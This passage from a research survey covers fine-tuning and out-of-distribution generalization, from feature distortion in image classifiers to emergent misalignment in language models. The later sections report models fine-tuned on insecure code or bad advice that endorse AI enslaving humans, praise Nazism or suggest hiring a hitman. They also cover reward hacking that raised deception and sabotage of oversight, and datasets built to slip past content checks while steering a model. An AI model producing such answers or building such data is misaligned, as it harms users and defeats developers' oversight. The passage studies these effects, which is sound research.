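$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-vw_1)\,w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_1}{dt}=2(1-vw_1)\,v.$$

Multiplying the left equation by $v$ and the right one by $w_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal. So $v^2$ and $w_1^2$ always change at the same rate, and the difference $v^2-w_1^2$ keeps its starting value. If the head starts at 0, that value is −1. Training ends when $vw_1=1$, and substituting $w_1=1/v$ gives

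$$v^2-\frac{1}{v^2}=-1.$$

The solution is $v=0.786$ and $w_1=1.272$. If the head starts at 3, the difference is 8 instead, and the same steps give $v=2.85$.

| Method | Starting head | Final head | Final $w_1$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 2.85 | 0.351 | 1 | 2.85 |
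| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows fit the training example perfectly. In the two middle rows, the head has adapted to a changed $w_1$, so it gives the wrong output when applied to the unchanged $w_2$. Stopping training at a different moment would not help. If the head starts at 0, the output for (0, 1) would be right only when the head reached 1, but by then $w_1$ would be 1.41, and so would the output for the training example.

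### The conditions in the theorem

The theorem extends this argument to many features and many training examples. It gives a minimum for the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning, and this minimum holds at every moment of training. The training inputs must leave some directions uncovered, and the test inputs must include those directions. The pretrained features must respond to the uncovered directions and be close to the ideal ones. Finally, the head must start far from the ideal head $v_\star$. Kumar and colleagues measure this last condition by

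$$\varphi^2=\left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting head. The quantity is zero if the head starts at $v_\star$, but it is usually large for a head that starts at random values or at zero, which is the standard practice. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible beside that of full fine-tuning.

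With poor features, the result can reverse. Suppose the correct label is the sum of an input's three coordinates, but pretraining gave the coordinates feature weights of 1, 0.5 and 1, making the second too weak. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both labeled 1. Linear probing can't fit both. Its best head weight is 1.2, which gives outputs of 1.2 and 0.6. Full fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 fits both exactly and ends with a head weight of 0.96. For the unseen input (0, 0, 1), linear probing gives 1.2 and full fine-tuning gives 0.96, which is closer to the correct 1.

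The theorem shows that the starting head matters, which suggests running linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole network from the head it finds. Kumar and colleagues could prove that this works, but only for perfect pretrained features. Linear probing then already has zero error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. For imperfect features, they rely on experiments.

### Ten shifted datasets

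They tested the prediction on image classifiers, some pretrained with MoCo, which learns from unlabeled images, and others with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They trained each classifier on one of six datasets, chose the learning rate and stopping point using only in-distribution accuracy, and tested it on data that differed from the training set in a known way.

| Test set | How it differs from the training data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
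|---|---|---|---|
| STL | the same kinds of object, from another collection | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | new pictures collected in nearly the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes of the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17 | other subtypes of the same animals, such as polar bears instead of black bears | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet | photographs, clip art and paintings instead of sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% |
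| FMoW | satellite images of Africa and Europe instead of North America | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | a close replica of the original test set | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions instead of photographs | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches instead of photographs | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong | 27.8% | 45.7% |
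| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% |

In-distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning had the highest average on both kinds of test, at 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution.

Full fine-tuning won on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators designed them to resemble the original data. The theorem doesn't apply there, because the test inputs add few new directions. Linear probing's average lead comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it won by 18 to 24 points. All three classifiers started from CLIP, whose pretraining images already included a variety of photographs and sketches. On the other five test sets where linear probing won, it led by 2 to 6 points.

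Kumar and colleagues also checked whether full fine-tuning had trained for too long. They chose the settings for both methods by out-of-distribution accuracy, which developers normally can't do. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing, and full fine-tuning overtook linear probing only on the satellite images, at 40.2% against 37.1%. To test the condition about good features, they repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older MoCo network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then did better out-of-distribution too, at 71% against 66%.

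Other results confirm that the outcome depends on the pretrained network. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of models for brain-wave recordings, fine-tuning scored below a probe on the frozen network in 28 of 109 conditions. One model, EEGPT, lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, while another, CBraMod, gained in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ordering from Kumar and colleagues. Across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains, linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. Some of the images came from DomainNet, where Kumar and colleagues found their widest gap in favor of linear probing, so the type of shift can't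 be the whole explanation. Weaker pretrained features would produce this ordering, but other differences between the experiments might too.

### Do the features move as the theory predicts?

Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. In-distribution features moved further in 9 of 10 comparisons across datasets and methods. The exception was full fine-tuning on the satellite images.

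The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the linear network would suggest. In that network, the features of perpendicular inputs don't move at all, whereas on Living-17 the out-of-distribution features moved 89% as far as the others. A deep network probably computes similar features for polar bears and black bears, so training on one also changes the features of the other. The distances also don't show whether the two groups moved in compatible ways, which is what matters for a shared head.

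Linear probing first has a much larger effect. It made the features move about 17 times less on Living-17, 30 times less on CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 times less on DomainNet. Two other ways of protecting the features also improved out-of-distribution accuracy on Living-17. Kumar and colleagues got 77.7% with ordinary full fine-tuning, 80.4% with a learning rate ten times higher for the head, 80.0% with a penalty that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values, and 82.6% with linear probing first. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty to keep fine-tuning close to linear.

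### Why linear probing first helps

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the neural tangent kernel to look for the reason in RoBERTa. They found two effects. The first is that the model's answers are already closer to the labels after linear probing, so the error that drives changes in the features is smaller. Kumar and colleagues gave the same reason. The second effect comes from the size of the head's weights.

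Doubling the head's weights doubles how far one training step moves the features but quadruples the change in the output, so the features need to move only half as far to change the output by a given amount. Linear probing makes the head much larger because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, and only the head can change while the features are frozen. On RTE, a dataset for recognizing entailment, the norm of the head (the overall size of its weights) rose from 0.78 to 31 after linear probing but stayed at 0.78 after full fine-tuning alone.

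Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning to separate the two effects. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, with or without linear probing first. At the same head size, linear probing first still led to smaller changes, so both effects contribute. With low-rank adapters on RTE, linear probing first also reduced the feature change from 10.6 to 4.6.

A large head makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points after linear probing followed by fine-tuning, and 53 points after fine-tuning alone. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. The analysis covers one pass over the data and assumes that the kernel description holds. All 13 text datasets were classification tasks with a new head.

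The benefit of linear probing first may not last when the task needs features the network doesn't have. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that probing first only delays distortion, because even with unlimited data the probe doesn't find the right head for the pretrained features. In the example with three inputs, the probe sets the head to 1.2 instead of 1 to make up for the weak second feature. Full fine-tuning from there fits both training inputs but ends with a head of 1.23, so the output for the unseen input is worse than if fine-tuning had started from a head of 0. In the paper's ReLU networks, the eventual distortion was comparable to that of ordinary full fine-tuning and large enough to hurt test performance.

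### Retraining only the last layer

Full fine-tuning can fail on new data by distorting features, or by keeping good features and giving them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied the second failure on Waterbirds, a dataset where the land or water background usually matches the type of bird. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on versions in which the background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network did worst.

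| Training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks recognized the birds about equally well. Even the network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background could detect the bird, although its answers mostly followed the spurious background when both were present.

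Kirichenko and colleagues therefore discarded the head and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. The mismatched pictures in this set are disambiguating examples, and only the head learns from them.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
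| CelebA (hair color) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The MNLI and CivilComments results come from BERT. The improvement on MNLI was about 9 points, compared with 18 on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Group DRO trains every layer with extra weight on the worst group and needs group labels for the whole training set. It reached 77.7% on MNLI, so retraining the head did not recover everything a model could learn from those data.

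These results are consistent with those of Kumar and colleagues, because the two groups tested different shifts. Waterbirds changes how often familiar birds and familiar backgrounds occur together. The theorem is about inputs in directions that the training data never cover, and retraining the head on a balanced set of familiar inputs can't correct its errors on those inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues also used data that showed which feature should count, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained their linear probes with only the ordinary training labels.

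Retraining the head works only if the network still represents the target feature. In pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the photograph was hard to decode when the digit predicted the label perfectly, but decodable when the digit was right 99% of the time. The first result agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that training on an easy feature can suppress a harder one. Retraining the head also has limits in larger networks. An ImageNet classifier followed shape over texture in 21% of pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining its head on pictures without their normal texture raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that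 on medical data retraining the head can help the worst group but still leaves models susceptible to spurious features.

### Lost or bypassed abilities in language models

Fine-tuned language models often get worse at things they could do before. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on specific tasks lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average. One model acknowledged 99.6% of questions that were not about food before it was fine-tuned on nutrition questions, and 10.7% afterward. Such a drop doesn't show whether fine-tuning destroyed the ability or only stopped the model from using it.

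Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose abilities they controlled. They pretrained a model on tasks that included counting a given letter in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's. The model could therefore learn to count b's, or keep counting a's and add one.

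Which of these the model did depended on how often it had counted b's in pretraining. When b's made up 0.1% of the counting examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on test strings where the shortcut held. When they made up 10% or 30%, it did well whether or not the shortcut held, provided at least some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. This is one of the more direct tests of the claim that pretraining affects which rule a model adopts, because Jain and colleagues changed only the mix of letters in the pretraining tasks. They did not measure how extractable either rule was.

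Jain and colleagues then studied models that had learned the shortcut and could no longer count a's when asked to. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and reduced performance on the new task. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. They conclude that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" over an intact ability. Both results were clearest with the small learning rates that developers typically use for fine-tuning. With a larger rate and little pretraining on b's, the probes became less accurate, so fine-tuning can also damage the ability itself.

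The last test was to retrain the models on the original task. If an ability is intact, it should return faster than a new one can develop. A model trained to write short stories, some with plot twists, was then trained to stop writing twists. After one version of this further training, 12% of its stories had twists, the same share as for a model trained without any.

| Steps of retraining on stories with twists | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | Twists never in pretraining |
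|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the one that had seen twists in pretraining relearned them much faster. Other versions of the training gave a similar result, though some had not suppressed the twists well initially. Jain and colleagues add that Kotha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in 2023 with different experimental setups.

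In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), transformers learned a formal grammar and then trained only on strings that avoided some of its rules. They quickly stopped using the missing rules, but the information about those rules in their representations deteriorated only after much longer training. So whether fine-tuning bypasses pretrained features or degrades them may depend on how long it runs, as well as on its learning rate. The amount of pretraining may matter too. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights.

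### Models that keep their output layer

In the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, distortion comes from a badly aligned head. A language model fine-tuned as an assistant keeps its pretrained output layer, which already fits its features, so much of the problem should disappear when the new task is close to what the model already does. Similarly, CLIP can classify pictures without fine-tuning by comparing them with written class names. Kumar and colleagues propose using that classifier as the starting head, as Wortsman and colleagues did at about the same time. The kernel account of Malladi and colleagues is consistent with this, since it applies to models that can already do the task through their existing output layer.

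Keeping the old head doesn't help as much when fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behavior, because that head fits the old answers. In the example with two inputs, suppose the head and both feature weights start at 1, so the network outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The developers want an output of 2 for both but train only on (1, 0). Training keeps $v^2-w_1^2$ at its initial value of 0, so $v$ and $w_1$ both end at 1.41. The output for (1, 0) is 2, but the output for (0, 1) is only 1.41.

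Linear probing would have raised both outputs to 2, and training only the features would have left (0, 1) at 1. Full fine-tuning gives a value in between because it splits the change between the head, which all inputs share, and a feature weight that only the trained input uses. In this example, then, how far a new behavior spreads depends on how much of the change happens in the shared head. Real language models have many partly shared layers, and no study appears to have tested the theorem directly on a language model that kept its output layer.

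The same reasoning suggests how to limit unwanted spread. Adding the example (0, 1) with its old output of 1 to the training data would force the network to raise the first feature weight relative to the second. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar remedy. It attributes forgetting to drift in how a model handles text like its pretraining data, and reports that penalizing this drift greatly reduces forgetting. The model can generate the text for this penalty itself, even after instruction tuning, but it needs enough spare capacity to learn the new task as well. Most experiments used models of at most 46 million weights, and only one used a model with billions.

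## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads: behavioral experiments on language models

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on examples from a single subject, and this can change how it behaves on other subjects. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. A February 2025 preprint introduced the term, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller journal account.

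### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the code came with no comment on the flaw. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a user who has had enough of their husband should do. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion to hire a hitman. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On standard tests, it also committed more ethical violations in social decisions and repeated more common falsehoods than the control models did.

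The 20% figure depends on ratings by another language model. According to the journal paper's supplement, GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. Betley and colleagues dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

Three control models show which part of the training data matters.

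| Fine-tuning data | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | ordinary code | flawed code | yes, about 20% |
| Secure code | ordinary code | sound code | nothing similar |
| Requested insecure code | flawed code, for a legitimate reason such as teaching | the same flawed code | nothing similar |
| Jailbreak data | something harmful | what the user asked for | nothing similar |

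The third row is the most informative because its answers are identical to those in the first row. Only the requests differ, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues propose that the effect depends on the intent the examples suggest. The rules "write flawed code" and "harm users who don't suspect it" both fit the original data, but the second no longer fits once the user has asked for the flaw.

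In the journal's published peer-review file, a referee objected that this interpretation reads too much into the model. The teaching requests might be strong, benign cues that override what the code would otherwise teach. The control result is consistent with both accounts, and under either one, the model learns something different from the same outputs when the prompts change.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers that a model had written while instructed to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but many of the numbers had unpleasant associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, whereas models trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. Misalignment spread well beyond the training tasks, but it was more common when the format resembled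 the training data. The numbers model gave misaligned answers most often when questions were phrased like its training prompts and asked for a short list, and the insecure-code model gave more of them when it had to answer in Python or JSON.

### Bad advice and very small adapters

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on plain text instead of insecure code. Each of their three datasets pairs ordinary questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in open chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that all three kinds of advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

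Later work has reproduced this on a larger set of questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects, collecting eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Turner and colleagues also showed that a very small change to the model is enough. They used a single low-rank adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. With rank 1, the adapter formula from Hu and colleagues reduces to

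$$h=W_0x+b\,(a\cdot x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two lists of numbers. Whatever the input, the adapter adds the same vector $b$ to the layer's output and only varies how much of it to add, through the single number $a\cdot x$. An adapter this small has little room to create new features. The variety of the harmful answers must come mostly from how the frozen layers respond to a push in one direction, and pretraining and earlier fine-tuning determined those responses. To remain a narrow specialist in bad medical advice, the model would need an $a\cdot x$ close to zero on all other text.

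Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training rank-1 and larger adapters for a 14-billion-weight model on the risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they retrained it on the bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model a second time. Answer length had separated good data from bad, much as the presence of "the" did in the tasks of Warstadt and colleagues.

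### Two rules that fit the same advice

These experiments resemble the ones with ambiguous labels, except that the labels are whole answers. For example, at least two rules would produce the answers in the medical dataset, and those rules differ only on prompts that the dataset doesn't contain.

| Prompt | "Give bad advice about medicine" | "Give bad advice" | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
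| A medical question | bad answer | bad answer | all |
| Any other question | good answer | bad answer | none |

The dataset has no disambiguating examples, such as good answers to questions about cars or cooking. It corresponds to the runs of Lovering and colleagues with a spurious-only rate of zero, in which only the model's inductive bias could decide the outcome. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, a coauthor of the journal paper, similarly suggests that training rewards malicious behavior in one domain and applies no offsetting pressure to stay aligned elsewhere.

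The comparison is limited because these two rules, unlike the features in the grammar tasks, were reconstructed after the fact. Other rules fit just as well, such as "play a reckless character" or "mislead people who trust you".

A chat model also gives good answers to nearly every prompt before fine-tuning. Learning the narrow rule would leave most of that behavior unchanged, so we might expect it to be easier than learning the general rule. We need measurements inside the network to explain why a model would learn the general rule anyway.

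The models also do not follow either rule consistently. Outside medicine, they give bad answers some of the time, whereas the general rule predicts they always would and the narrow rule predicts they never would. In the review file, Betley and colleagues offer an intuition for this, though they say it is not a rigorous explanation. A request may activate several personas in the model, some of them misaligned, and random sampling then determines which one shapes the answer.

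The general behavior can appear later than the narrow one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at intervals while fine-tuning them on insecure code. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task at the last check before they could detect broad misalignment, so stopping early is one possible remedy. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task. Some of this difference may come from the test, whose questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice. A test can also miss small shifts, so misalignment may begin earlier than these figures suggest.

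### Surveyed researchers did not expect it

Before releasing the preprint, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* refers to a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect, and concludes that researchers understand the inductive biases of language models poorly. Rating listed results is easier than forecasting them, since the correct outcome is already on the list.

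One of the journal's referees thought the result was unsurprising. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is about misuse, whereas their model volunteers harmful answers to harmless questions. Their experiments support this distinction. The jailbroken control model complied with harmful requests without showing the same broad misalignment, and the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.

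### The role of pretraining

Training chat models to be helpful and harmless after pretraining might teach them to treat "aligned" and "misaligned" as two opposite ways of behaving. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's code model, on insecure code. A base model has had pretraining but no such further training. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the same base model trained on secure code did not.

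Fine-tuning on insecure code also produced misaligned answers in a base model, so the effect doesn't require safety training, and pretraining is the likelier source. It is less certain whether base models are more susceptible than chat models. The base model had a higher rate of misaligned answers than the chat version of the same model, but Betley and colleagues caution that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this setting. For example, a web page that pops up the message "join my cult" could count as either. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite order when they gave models unfinished sentences to complete. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score of the chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 by 3.74 points more than secure code did, on a scale of 0 to 10. The difference was 1.82 points for its base version.

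Other evidence suggests that the starting point matters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, within two families of open models, insecure code produced emergent misalignment only in the versions specialized for coding. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped predict how misaligned the answers to each question would be afterward, for the pretrained model as well as the chat version. This is close to what the extractability hypothesis predicts, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure how easily the model could detect competing features.

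### Harmless data that changes wider behavior

Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's wider behavior. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated two earlier experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. After training on crude but harmless toilet humor, 4.52% did. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline for unusual but benign data, so a 5% rate after training on harmful data would be weak evidence that the harmfulness caused the misalignment.

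Betley and other colleagues studied the broader phenomenon in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In a comment on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a report on a Georgia Tech class project, Betley says that the paper's dataset about birds is not exactly about misalignment but that plenty of misalignment appears there anyway. In another result mentioned in the discussion, a trigger that never appeared in the training data caused a behavior that never appeared there either. Misalignment may then be one instance of a more general tendency, which the project's author describes as fine-tuning summoning a persona that the model can easily reach from its initial weights.

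In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in how harmless tasks were scored, and the models went on to misbehave in other ways. According to the review file, however, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on similar cheating in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without producing broad misalignment.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately build a dataset that passes a company's content checks and still steers the behavior of a model fine-tuned on it. The checks look at individual examples, but the problem may be in the rule that the examples suggest together.

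### What should count as emergent misalignment

Published rates of emergent misalignment vary widely, partly because researchers ask the models different questions. Betley and colleagues selected some of their eight main questions because they produced interesting behavior. They also wrote 48 questions before seeing the results, and Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was only 6% on these, compared with 20% on the eight. The referees raised the same issue. Betley and colleagues answered that they aimed to show that the effect exists, and that its exact size varies with the model and the prompt.

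The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and different rules for scores exactly at the cutoff, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also object that the judge's instructions open with the researcher's worry that the model might be harmful, which may lower the ratings.

Some of the answers that the judge marks as misaligned are only off-topic. If a model trained on risky financial advice recommends a gamble when someone asks how to make a quick buck, which is one of the eight questions, it is doing what it was trained to do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the training domain. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* draws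 a finer distinction between three kinds of behavior:

- giving bad answers within the training domain
- dragging the training domain into an open question, as when a model trained on finance answers "What is your wish?" with risky investment tips
- behaving badly across the board, in ways unrelated to the domain

The author counts only the last kind as emergent. To test this stricter definition, the author fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on ordinary public datasets and gave the judge a description of each one. Many answers that the standard judge had flagged no longer counted as emergent misalignment. For example, the model trained on fiction had replied to a worried scuba diver with a rambling story. Another model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looks more like a small model's lack of knowledge than misalignment. With the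 stricter judge, the finance and fiction datasets still produced traces of emergent misalignment on some kinds of question.

Betley replied that these errors cast little doubt on whether the effect exists, since anyone can read the answers and find clear cases. They matter more when researchers compare models, because one model may seem more misaligned only because it returns to its training subject more often. He recommends very narrow datasets, such as the numbers dataset, where this confusion is easy to spot.

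*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* includes a measurement that does not require a judge to score each new answer. It uses fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. The medical and finance models shifted toward the misaligned answer on all 50 pairs, and the sports model did so on 49. The medical model's result is unsurprising because the researchers selected the pairs from its own output. The finance and sports results are better evidence because those models shifted toward answers written by a model with different training.

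### Does the effect grow with model size?

The word "emergent" in "emergent misalignment" is disputed. In research on language models, it usually describes an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. One referee called the term hype and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. Betley and colleagues kept it, partly because other papers already used it and partly because they see the effect grow with scale, though the evidence for that growth is mixed.

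| Work | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | very low in the first two, about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1 |
| Turner and colleagues | open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights | rises with size, except in the Gemma family |
| Dickson and colleagues | models with 1 to 32 billion weights | falls with size, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |
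| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights | rises with size (correlation of 0.67 for insecure code, 0.90 for bad medical advice) |

Schreiber and Goldstein used a stricter test than the others, counting a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code lowered its alignment significantly more than training on secure code did in both of two runs. Only two of the 12 open models passed, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed the effect in one run. The correlation between model size and the effect for insecure code depends mostly on four large models. Two of these are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and a third is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

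The training data can matter as much as model size. With bad medical advice, all 12 models in their comparison became significantly misaligned, including the small ones. *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast within one model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, while the review file gives 18% for medical advice. GPT-4.1 reached 48% with either dataset. Turner and colleagues found that bad advice can misalign a model with half a billion weights, so the effect does not fit the strict definition of an emergent ability. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that weak models are incapable of it, and claim only that it is stronger in larger ones.

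An effect that grows with model size would fit the experiments of Warstadt and colleagues, in which models pretrained on more text relied less on surface features and more on abstract ones. A larger model may more easily connect a security flaw with an intention to harm, whereas bad medical advice is obviously harmful and requires no such inference. But larger models also differ in their training data, and they give more coherent answers, so the coherence filter removes fewer of their misaligned answers. None of these comparisons varied pretraining while keeping model size and fine-tuning fixed.

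## Measurements inside the model: is the broad solution the easier one?

Fine-tuning a chat model on bad advice in one narrow domain usually teaches it the broad rule of behaving badly in general, even though the narrow rule of giving bad advice only in that domain would change less of its behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues got models to learn each rule and compared the two solutions inside the network.

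### Making a model learn the narrow rule

The researchers first looked at models that had become broadly misaligned after training on different narrow datasets. These models had converged on the same linear representation of misalignment, a single direction in activation space that the researchers could use to control how misaligned the output was. Because the datasets covered different subjects, the shared direction must reflect something other than subject matter.

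To get the narrow solution, they had to add a term to the training loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here $P(y)$ can stand for the probability that the original model gives to a continuation $y$, and $Q(y)$ for the probability after fine-tuning. Suppose the original model gives a sensible continuation probability 0.95 and a reckless one 0.05. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.33. If it changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, the divergence is only 0.001. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, describes the method as applying this penalty to aligned examples from outside the training domain.

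With the penalty, a model can learn to give bad answers in one domain while staying close to its old behavior elsewhere, so the network can represent the narrow rule. The model adopts that rule only under this extra pressure, which substitutes for the disambiguating examples that the original dataset lacked.

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier in three respects:

- It reaches a lower loss.
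- It is more robust to perturbation, so disturbing it does less damage.
- It has more influence on the pretraining distribution, which means that the direction matters more to what the model predicts on text like its pretraining data.

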